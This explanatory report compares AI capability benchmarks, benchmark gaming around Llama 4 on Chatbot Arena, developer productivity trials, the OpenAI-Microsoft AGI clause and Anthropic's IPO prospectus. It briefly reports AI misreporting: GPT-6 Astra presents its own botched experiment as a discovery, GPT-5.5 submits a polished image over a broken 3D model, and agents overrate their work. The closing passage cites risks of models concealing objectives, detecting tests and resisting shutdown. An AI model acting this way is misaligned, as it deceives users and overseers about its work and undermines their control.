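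The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems, because two people who each accepted 2.5% of the projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The failures are more convincing, because many were too crude to dispute. About 18% of the AI deliverables had corrupt or unusable files, and 36% were incomplete. One video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes, and in another project a house looked different from one view to the next.

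### Why one test suggested near parity and the other almost none

The difference is probably mostly due to the types of file the two tests require. Brand and Burnham (2026) compared the tests in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, written for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. They note that GDPval consists mostly of research and writing tasks, delivered as text or office documents, while the Remote Labor Index mostly requires images, video, sound and 3D models, which AI systems handle much less well. Mazeika and colleagues needed work that evaluators could inspect in a web browser, so they excluded back-end programming, at which AI is comparatively good. The first agents also had only an hour per project and little of the relevant software, so the launch scores may have understated what the models could do.

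Length does not seem to be the explanation, even though the freelance projects take people about four times as long on average. When the Center for AI Safety later grouped the projects by how long they had taken the freelancers, models did no worse on the longer ones. They failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and finished some long ones in minutes.

Both tests give the system all the information it needs, so the supplied context can't explain the difference. It does make both tests easier than office work, where an employee often has to find out what the client wants and which of several old files is the right one. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context, the models did worse.

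Both tests also count a tie as a success. This affects how to read the GDPval score, because parity is then higher than 50%. Suppose two equally good professionals compete and graders call 20% of the comparisons a tie. Each wins 40%, so each has a score of 60% for wins and ties combined. In general:

score at parity = 50% + half the share of ties

Claude Opus 4.1 was therefore further behind the experts than 47.6% suggests.

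The last difference is that a GDPval grader picks the better of two products, even if both have faults, while the Remote Labor Index requires work that a client would accept. A handsome report with one wrong figure might beat a dull report that leaves out half the analysis, but a client who needed that figure would send the report back. GDPval can therefore overstate how much of an AI's work is usable. The Remote Labor Index can understate it, because it fails any work that is worse than the freelancer's, while a real client might gladly take a slightly worse logo at a tenth of the price.

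### The scores in 2026

Scores on both tests have risen quickly.

| Date | Best GDPval score (wins and ties) | Best Remote Labor Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| February 2026 | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 4.2% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Latest published | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |

The February GDPval score consisted of 60% wins and 14% ties. With that share of ties, a model equal to the experts would have scored 57%, so this model was well ahead of them. The 84.9% score comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. OpenAI has since moved to an internal second version of GDPval with longer projects. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor on that version. It gives neither model's score, so the gain doesn't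 show how close the model is to human level.

Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports new freelance results of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for its Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Some reports, including The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, give an earlier figure for Fable 5, 16.1%, which covered only 218 of the 240 projects. Fable 5 still led Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard in July 2026. No score for Astra or the later Fable models appears to be public.

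GPT-5.5 matched or beat experts on 84.9% of GDPval tasks, but in the other test it matched or beat freelancers on 6.3% of their projects. Whether a writer calls its work "human-level" therefore depends almost entirely on which test they choose.

Agents now do better on the freelance projects partly because they get up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticises the work before submission. The model also makes a large difference. Fable 5 did almost twice as well as Opus 4.8 in a similar setup, though it had a budget of $150 per project and Opus 4.8 had $50. The larger budget is not far below $200, the median cost of a project when a person did it.

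The Center also tried an AI judge, which would have been much cheaper than human evaluators. The AI judge scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, almost three times the score human evaluators gave it. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to have built was malformed, and an evaluator had to open the model to notice. Companies that use AI to grade AI could therefore overstate their systems' abilities unintentionally.

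### METR's time horizon

A third measure expresses ability in working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it for METR. They first timed people with the relevant expertise on a range of tasks, mainly in software. AI systems then attempted the same tasks repeatedly, and the researchers fitted a curve to each system's success rate. A version of the curve is:

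success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h. When t equals h, the success rate is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50%, whatever the value of k. For a model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a k of 1, the curve gives:

| Time a skilled person needs | Model's success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% |
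| 60 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% |

A one-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The model may need only five minutes. As *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out, the horizon is not the time an agent can work unattended.

*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put GPT-4's time horizon at 3.5 minutes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) put the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. This is at least a 270-fold increase in three years, or one doubling every four to five months. Kwa and colleagues had earlier found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster from 2024.

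METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It can only estimate the 50% point well if there are enough tasks on both sides of it, including some that the model usually fails. Once a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, METR can't distinguish a horizon of 20 hours from one of 60. The true value behind "at least 16 hours" could therefore be much higher.

A model's horizon at 50% success is a poor guide to its dependability, because horizons are much shorter at a success rate that an employer might accept. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. If the same ratio held for Mythos Preview, its horizon would fall from 16 hours at 50% to about four hours at 80%. As a rough extrapolation from the illustrative curve above, a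 model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% would reach 99% success only on tasks of about ten minutes.

The tasks also favour AI, because a computer can score all of them automatically and developers can train models most effectively on work of that kind. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which reanalyses METR's data on 228 tasks, finds that the time a task takes a person predicts fairly well how hard it will be for AI, though less regularly for tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes. On the freelance projects, human time does not predict difficulty at all. A horizon of 16 hours therefore describes software work and does not mean that AI can do two days of any office job.

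### The difference between a task and a job

All three measures test tasks that have a brief, an end and a result someone can judge. A person with a job also has to decide which tasks need doing, agree on them with other people, and deal with the consequences for months or years. Software can therefore take over important tasks without replacing the worker, as radiologists found when programs became able to read scans.

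The designers of the tests left out much of this on purpose. GDPval excludes work that needs a lot of unwritten knowledge, a company's own software or communication with other people. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that involve dealing with the client or working in a team. These exclusions are reasonable for a test that has to be repeatable, but they mean, as both papers acknowledge, that a perfect score would not show that AI could replace the people in these occupations. Brand and Burnham expect that AI capable of high scores would instead lead those people to spend more time planning, delegating and checking. Checking can use up much of the time saved, and in one 2025 trial AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

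Responsibility is especially hard to test. An employee who makes a mistake is expected to notice it, report it and fix it, and may be fired for failing to. The Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work and rarely criticise it, so it added the second agent as a critic. The critic can catch faults in a file, but a client can't hold it responsible if a building plan turns out to be wrong a year later.

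The tests also do not measure learning on the job. Each assignment stands alone, so a system that learned from the first would score no higher than one that forgot everything. Even a month-long time horizon would not show that a system can learn this way, because a month spent on one well-specified program is different from a month in a new job, when a person is expected to improve.

### How fast the gap at work is closing

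The most striking recent evidence of progress is a prototype operating system that Claude Fable 5.2 designed at an Anthropic engineer's request, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Starting from an empty folder, the model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a system that boots on a laptop, with its own drivers, file storage and login screen. This is far beyond anything in METR's task set. But Anthropic chose and reported the example itself, and one success doesn't show how often such projects fail. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, the same model scored 51.4%, and the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 53.9%.

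Independent users are impressed too. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing, the business professor Ethan Mollick calls the model "almost" AGI. He defines AGI here as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He adds that this definition excludes most actual jobs, because computer work is only part of them.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch's researchers tested models on their organisation's own work, including graphic design and planning research, and held them to the standards they apply to staff. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. None of the work would have passed without revision. Astra once ran an experiment on other models but limited the length of their answers so tightly that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures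 as an important discovery about the models. A junior researcher might make the same mistake, but a good one would probably wonder why so many answers were blank.

Epoch set the standards and judged the results itself, so another employer might be more lenient. It also dropped a chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right the first time, and Epoch has partly automated that step. Removing tasks once AI can do them keeps the average down and hides some of the progress. Even so, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that these newer models did not meet the employee standard either.

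The freelance market offers evidence from clients spending their own money. Upwork told investors in early 2026 that AI was reducing demand for contracts of $500 or less, according to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese article on freelance platforms. Entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, but the market as a whole fell by 19.1%, so AI may not explain all of the decline. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 joint study with Upwork, reports that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Both companies benefit from presenting the change as a shift to better work, and Huxiu reports that average pay for generative AI and creative contracts fell by 13% while their number rose by 90%.

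The median project in the Remote Labor Index cost $200, well inside the price range where Upwork sees clients leaving, yet the best AI tested still fails about 84% of the index's projects. One reason for the difference is that the freelance market includes much more writing and translation than the index does. Clients also don't need work as good as a freelancer's if a chatbot's version is adequate and almost free. AI can therefore take paid work from people well before it can do that work as well as they do, so a fall in freelance hiring is poor evidence that AI has reached human level.

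## Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena and how developers report their own tests

Developers run many of the tests the public uses to judge their models. They decide which version of a model to enter, which benchmarks to use and which scores to publish, as OpenAI did when it launched GPT-6 Astra. In April 2025, Meta advertised its new Llama 4 model with a score from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a website that ranks models by popular vote, but the score belonged to a version nobody could download.

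### From votes to ratings

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types any question and receives answers from two unnamed models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the four possible votes: A is better, B is better, a tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a famous name can't sway it. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues report in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) that about 90,000 people cast 240,000 votes in the first nine months, and that the votes agreed well with experts' judgements.

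A simple win rate would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. The Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that is also common in sport. On the Arena's scale, it works like this:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning a vote. A lead of 100 points raises the higher-rated model's chance to 64%, and a lead of 200 raises it to 76%. A computer searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose voters prefer A to B 64% of the time, and B to C 64% of the time. The best fit puts A 100 points above B and B 100 points above C, so the formula predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time, even if voters have never compared the two directly.

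Only the differences between Arena ratings matter, and no person is rated, so the ratings show how often voters prefer one model to another but not how close either is to human level. An inflated rating therefore mainly misleads people about which company is ahead. Appearing to be ahead was still worth a lot of money. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that investors were judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores.

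### Two versions of Maverick

Meta released two Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025. The larger, Maverick, appeared in second place on the Arena. According to Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Maverick had a "best-in-class performance to cost ratio", with "an experimental chat version" scoring 1,417. This sentence combined the released model's price with a different model's rating.

Users who tried the released model soon noticed that it wrote differently from the experimental version on the Arena. Three days later the Arena's operators published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. Its answers were longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons, The Decoder (2025) reported. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the operators called it "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. They then added the released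 version, which came 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

Meta answered that it experimented with many versions and that this one was designed for chat. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the Arena had no explicit rule against customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. Meta had disclosed the customisation, but in words few readers would have understood. Meta's head of generative AI denied a more serious accusation, that the company had trained its models on test questions.

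In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". As quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better scores. LeCun had not run the Llama 4 team, and he was leaving to found a rival company. But he had worked at Meta for more than a decade, and his account fits what the Arena had already published. His account is the closest this case has to evidence that people inside Meta knew the results were misleading.

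The released Maverick was a respectable model. It ranked 15th of the 101 models in Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks at the time of its release, according to Epoch's *Llama 4 Maverick*.

### The private tests

A few weeks later, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published an audit of the Arena, *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They combined data from several sources, covering two million contests, 243 models and 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected a sample of contests from the live site to look for unreleased models under code names.

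"The Leaderboard Illusion" identified 27 private Meta variants on Chatbot Arena's main leaderboard in March 2025, just before the Llama 4 launch, and 16 more on a separate leaderboard for images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories had none. A developer could test many variants, publish the rating of the one it liked best and never disclose the others.

Most of the lead researchers worked for Cohere, which sells language models and had entered several in the Arena. They began investigating after noticing that the site showed their model to voters less often than models from larger companies. Their commercial interest is a reason to check the figures, which the Arena's operators did.

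### The best of 27

Selective publication inflates a score even if every variant is equally good. Each measured rating is the true rating plus some luck, because a limited number of voters happened to see particular answers. If the luck follows the usual bell curve, any one variant has only a 2.3% chance of being overrated by more than two standard deviations. Among 27 variants, the chance that at least one is overrated by that much is

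1 − 0.977²⁷ ≈ 47%

The highest of 27 measured ratings of a model is, on average, 2.0 standard deviations above its true rating. A developer that published the highest would therefore overstate the model's rating by about that much, without altering any votes.

A rating's standard deviation depends on the number of votes. With 3,000 votes against similarly rated opponents, a win rate has a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points (0.5 ÷ √3,000). Near 50%, each percentage point corresponds to about seven rating points, so the rating's standard deviation is roughly 6.3 points.

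| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best, in standard deviations | In rating points, with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 |

A 13-point advantage raises the expected win rate against an otherwise equal opponent from 50% to about 52%. This small difference in quality can move a model several places in a crowded table. Singh and colleagues showed this by entering the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

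By the same calculation, luck probably explains little of Maverick's fall from second place to 32nd. The part of the table around Cohere's models had about one model for every four points. At that density, thirty places would correspond to about 120 points, roughly nine times the advantage from picking the luckiest of 27 equal variants. Most of the difference must have come from the model itself, which Meta had tuned to please voters and did not release.

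### The Arena's reply

In its published response, the Arena team estimated that private testing raises a rating by about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. It added that the effect shrinks as new votes arrive, which is correct if the published rating combines old and new votes. Another 3,000 votes would then halve the excess, and another 27,000 would reduce it to a tenth. But companies announce ratings, and newspapers report them, on launch day, when the excess is largest. If a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, the team agreed to mark its model's rating as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

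Singh and colleagues had claimed a much larger effect based on a simulation, giving it as about 100 points from ten variants in a summary but about 50 points from twenty in the main text. The Arena team objected that these numbers depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differed. The objection is sound, because by the arithmetic above, the first figure requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27. If variants differ that much, however, the developer is also finding a model that voters really prefer. The Arena team regards this as a benefit of testing, and it would be one if the developer released that model.

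The Arena team also said the identical models' scores of 1,052 and 1,069 had overlapping margins of error and so didn't show a real difference. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism that a company could publish the higher of two scores that differ only by chance.

The Arena team said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It had tested nine variants for Cohere in 2025, including image models, which was more than for OpenAI or xAI. This weakens the charge of favouritism, though Cohere had submitted some of the nine for the audit.

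Developers also gain training data from the Arena, because they receive the questions that users put to their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the Arena's data and Google 19.2%. To test the effect of this data, they trained three copies of a small model with different amounts of it. On 500 questions from the Arena, the copy trained without Arena data beat a comparison model from Meta 23.5% of the time, while the copy trained with 70% Arena data won 49.9% of the time. On a general knowledge test, the copy with 70% Arena data scored 65.9%, slightly lower than the 66.5% scored by the copy without any.

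The Arena team pointed out that an AI judge, not human voters, decided these contests. The result therefore doesn't measure how much a model would gain on the live leaderboard, but it shows that a developer can make a model much better at Arena-style questions without improving its general knowledge.

### Microsoft's "Sparks" paper

Two years before Llama 4, researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, also published results for a version of a model that the public could not use. Their March 2023 paper, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues), examined an early version of GPT-4 and concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, still incomplete version of AGI.

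The team asked GPT-4 to do unusual things, such as write a proof in rhyme or draw a unicorn in a programming language meant for diagrams. This was a sensible precaution, because the researchers did not know what was in the training data and assumed that it might include every existing benchmark. But they couldn't be sure that their own tasks were new to GPT-4. OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about the data, so outsiders couldn't check. They also couldn't repeat the tests on the same version, because OpenAI had continued to train the model before releasing it.

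Bubeck and colleagues acknowledged that their approach was subjective and informal, and they described failures in arithmetic and planning at length. The main problem is that their title went beyond their evidence. Striking examples show that a model can do something, but not how often it fails. The claim of "sparks" is so vague that it could hardly be proved wrong, and it is compatible even with the 27% that GPT-4 later scored on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. But readers who took the paper as a sign that AGI was close would have underestimated the gap.

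### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

Developers can also sincerely believe their overstated claims. In a randomised trial, METR tested how well people judge the help they get from AI (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). Sixteen experienced programmers listed a total of 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools.

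The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. They misjudged this even though they had no product to sell and had just done the work themselves.

The slowdown was uncertain, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%, and the participants knew their projects unusually well. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust conclusion than "AI slows down developers".

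That caution was justified. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten programmers who had taken part in the first trial needed 18% less time with AI than without it, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new participants needed 4% less, with a margin from 15% less to 9% more. Both results are consistent with no effect, but METR thinks AI probably did speed these programmers up, and by more than it measured.

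Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part in METR's trial, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. Suppose AI saves no time on eight of a programmer's ten tasks and 90% on the other two. If he submits only the first eight, the trial will find no benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. The trial is therefore weak evidence about the size of the benefit, and the slowdown of early 2025 should not be quoted as a fact about current tools.

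Self-reported gains are much larger. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the typical respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much more valuable their work had become, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for things that would otherwise not have been worth doing, such as a polished dashboard for data that only they will look at.

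METR examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about the first trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed answered, so the sample may also overrepresent enthusiasts.

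AI companies have relied on similar surveys to judge how much their models speed up their own research. According to METR, Anthropic used surveys of fewer than 20 people in its reports on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and an informal poll of 130 in its report on Claude Mythos. A company head who announces a threefold acceleration from such a survey may be repeating what his engineers honestly told him.

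### Results against a developer's interest

Companies also publish unwelcome results. OpenAI published GDPval results in which a competitor's model came first. In February 2026 it reported flaws in SWE-bench Verified, a widely quoted benchmark of 500 real programming problems that it had helped select in 2024. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that some of the benchmark's problems had appeared in the training data of leading models, including OpenAI's. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a harder one, SWE-bench Pro. It later withdrew that recommendation.

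Contamination raises scores, but the audit also found faulty tests, which lower them. These affected about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved everything correctly could have lost up to 16 points. This finding favoured OpenAI because it offered an innocent reason why scores had stopped rising. Anthropic's models also had slightly higher scores than OpenAI's at the time. But the finding about training data cast doubt on results that OpenAI had used in its own advertising, and a company interested only in high scores would not have published it.

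Anthropic has reported that it has not seen a sustained doubling of its own pace of progress, which would mean achieving in six months what used to take a year. Claiming that AI had doubled its pace would have impressed investors, so the report is evidence against the view that laboratories always claim as much as they can. But the finding also partly serves Anthropic's interest, because its safety policy calls for stricter precautions if AI greatly accelerates research. Outside review is useful when a company has reasons both to overstate and to understate its progress. METR (2026) lists a review of Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated research among its recent work.

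These cases show that companies publish some bad news, but not how much remains unpublished. The 27 Meta variants became known only because outsiders looked for them.

### Industry's weight in research

Independent checks are difficult because companies control much of what researchers need. In *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Science, 2023), Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Nearly 70% of new American PhDs in AI went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. The share of papers at leading conferences with at least one industry co-author grew from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. These figures predate ChatGPT, and spending on computing has grown greatly since.

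Companies also receive most of the data from public testing. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together had received 62.8% of the Arena's data, 68 times as much as a group of leading academic and non-profit laboratories.

In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Abdalla and Abdalla compared the technology industry's funding of universities to the tobacco industry's. Of the computer science professors whose funding sources they could identify at four leading universities, more than half had received money from large technology companies. They did not compare the results of professors who had taken the money with those of professors who hadn't, so the study does not show that company money changes what researchers find.

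In medicine, a 2017 review by Cochrane, a network that evaluates medical evidence, found that studies sponsored by a drug or device maker reported favourable results about 27% more often than other studies. Nobody appears to have shown a similar effect in research on AI capabilities. The effect could be smaller there, because outsiders can rerun many benchmarks on a released model within days, while repeating a drug trial takes years. It could also be larger, because a company can test dozens of versions in private, whereas medical researchers usually have to register a trial before it starts.

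A direct study would compare the scores that companies announced for many models with independent reruns of the same benchmarks. If the announced scores were usually higher, the study would then have to separate differences in test harness from selective reporting. Maverick would be an extreme case, because its announced rating came from a different model than the one outsiders could test.

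## OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, Anthropic's prospectus and the money attached to the claim

A company that publishes a flattering test score rarely risks more than embarrassment. For years, a formal claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI would have had much larger consequences, because its contract with Microsoft tied rights and payments to that event. Anthropic faced a different check on its claims when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026, because American law holds a company responsible for what it tells investors in a prospectus.

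### The AGI clause

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The licence would not cover anything that counted as AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording from then on. The only public definition of AGI was the economic one in OpenAI's charter, which is too vague to settle a commercial dispute. OpenAI later said on its website that its non-profit board would decide when the company had reached AGI.

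In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed that OpenAI would have achieved AGI once it had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion. This comes from documents that The Information described in December 2024. The agreement itself was not public, and Willison quotes the report second-hand.

This definition depended on profit rather than intelligence, so a mediocre system that sold extremely well would have qualified. And because a system only had to be capable of generating the required profits, OpenAI might have used an optimistic sales forecast to argue that it had achieved AGI.

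The terms changed again in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its for-profit business. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Verification would end Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at verification or in 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to OpenAI's technology would stop being exclusive at AGI, but its licence for models and products would last until 2032 regardless.

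In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition and the process for applying it were unchanged. Two months later they amended the deal, and OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) published identical terms on 27 April. OpenAI's payments now continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage as before but with a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. The press article *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* gives the percentage as 20% and says the companies did not specify the cap.

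The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) reported that the panel no longer exists and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce AGI, but the companies' own statements mention neither the panel nor AGI. The changes they describe remove the link between AGI and payments and end exclusivity outright. The companies haven't said what happened to Microsoft's access to research methods, which under the October terms lasted until the panel verified AGI or until 2030. If that term survives, the panel could still be needed to verify AGI.

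Willison and the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) both infer from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore", according to an Axios report quoted by Tech Trenches, a software engineer's newsletter. The panel therefore probably no longer has a role, though only the full contract could settle this.

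### Who gained from an early or a late declaration

| Terms | Who or what decided | What Microsoft would lose at AGI | Who gained from an early declaration | Who gained from a late one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | Rights to the AGI technology | OpenAI | Microsoft |
| 2023 (reported) | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profits | The same | OpenAI, but only once it could pay its investors | Microsoft |
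| October 2025 | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Revenue share, exclusivity, research methods | OpenAI | Microsoft |
| April 2026 | Nothing, for payments | No payments | Neither | Neither |

Under the first three versions, OpenAI had a contractual reason to say that AGI had arrived, and Microsoft had a reason to deny it. At a 20% share, Microsoft received $2 billion of every $10 billion in OpenAI's revenue, and those payments would have stopped if the panel had verified the claim. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was therefore defending his company's contract when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025 that claiming an AGI milestone was "nonsensical benchmark hacking", though he may well have been right.

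Microsoft's interests were more mixed than the clause alone suggests. After October 2025 it owned about 27% of OpenAI, a stake it valued at roughly $135 billion. If news of AGI had raised OpenAI's value by 1.5%, that stake would have gained about $2 billion, as much as Microsoft's share of $10 billion in annual OpenAI revenue. The October terms also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI itself, so it might one day have wanted to announce AGI.

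OpenAI also had reasons not to declare AGI. It relied on Microsoft for computing power, and in October 2025 it agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Under the earlier versions of the contract, a declaration would probably have started a lawsuit, and under the later one, a panel could have rejected it publicly. The contract attached money to a formal declaration, so OpenAI could say in interviews that AGI was close without triggering any of the contract's terms.

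The April amendment is weak evidence of what OpenAI's leaders believed. They gave up the right to stop paying revenue share once a panel verified AGI. If they had been confident that this would happen in 2027, the right would have been worth up to three years of payments. But in return they got a cap on the total and the freedom to sell through other cloud companies, which mattered because Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. They may also have expected AGI but not trusted a panel to verify it.

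Tech Trenches counts 129 days between the amendment and OpenAI's suggestion in September that AGI may have arrived, but concedes that the dates don't establish a motive. By September OpenAI no longer needed to convince a panel before the claim took effect, so the claim was easier to make. But making the claim could no longer release OpenAI from its payments, so the contract can't have been the reason. Any financial gain had to come from customers, recruits and future shareholders.

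### Why a prospectus is a useful comparison

Before its first sale of shares to the public (an initial public offering, or IPO), an American company files a registration statement called an S-1, whose main part is the prospectus, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, the company is liable for any important false statement or misleading omission in the S-1, even if it made the mistake honestly and with care. Buyers can recover their losses up to the offering price. In Anthropic's case, the theoretical maximum is about $81.3 billion (980 million shares × $83).

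Companies already on the stock market have more freedom to make predictions. A 1995 law protects their forecasts if they attach meaningful warnings, or if investors cannot prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. This "safe harbour" for forward-looking statements does not cover IPOs.

Two other rules limit how much a prospectus can reveal. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, although leaving out facts that undermine it can be misleading. Courts also still apply an older doctrine that lets specific warnings protect a forecast. Adding a warning costs almost nothing and could save the company billions, so lawyers have every reason to list each conceivable danger. A prospectus is therefore better evidence of what a company is prepared to claim for its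 products than of how worried its leaders are about those dangers.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026, after submitting a confidential draft in June. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, risks took up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. SpaceX, a rocket and AI company, listed in June.

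The prospectus's most informative statement about capability is in its risk factors. Anthropic wrote that its models produce much of its code, that this share is rising, and that they "increasingly perform our research", even on safety (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Because this claim is about the present and was made under strict liability, it deserves more trust than the same words in a launch post. But "increasingly" is vague and could describe a model that does a tenth of the research or most of it.

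The larger economic claims are harder to hold against the company because they are opinions about AI in general. In the draft, Anthropic argued that AI could reshape the global economy more profoundly than industrialisation, electricity or the internet had, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. No investor could prove that claim false this decade. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the company also cited an estimate by the research firm IDC that AI's cumulative economic impact would reach $22.5 trillion by 2031, and called it probably too low. That is about a fifth of a single year's world output, spread over several years, so the estimate by itself is far too small to indicate a new industrial revolution.

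The limits Anthropic disclosed mostly concern control. It can't fully assess the safety of its models because they may recognise that they are being tested. The models have become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and new abilities can go unnoticed until after release. The company wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models might resist being shut down. It added that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident.

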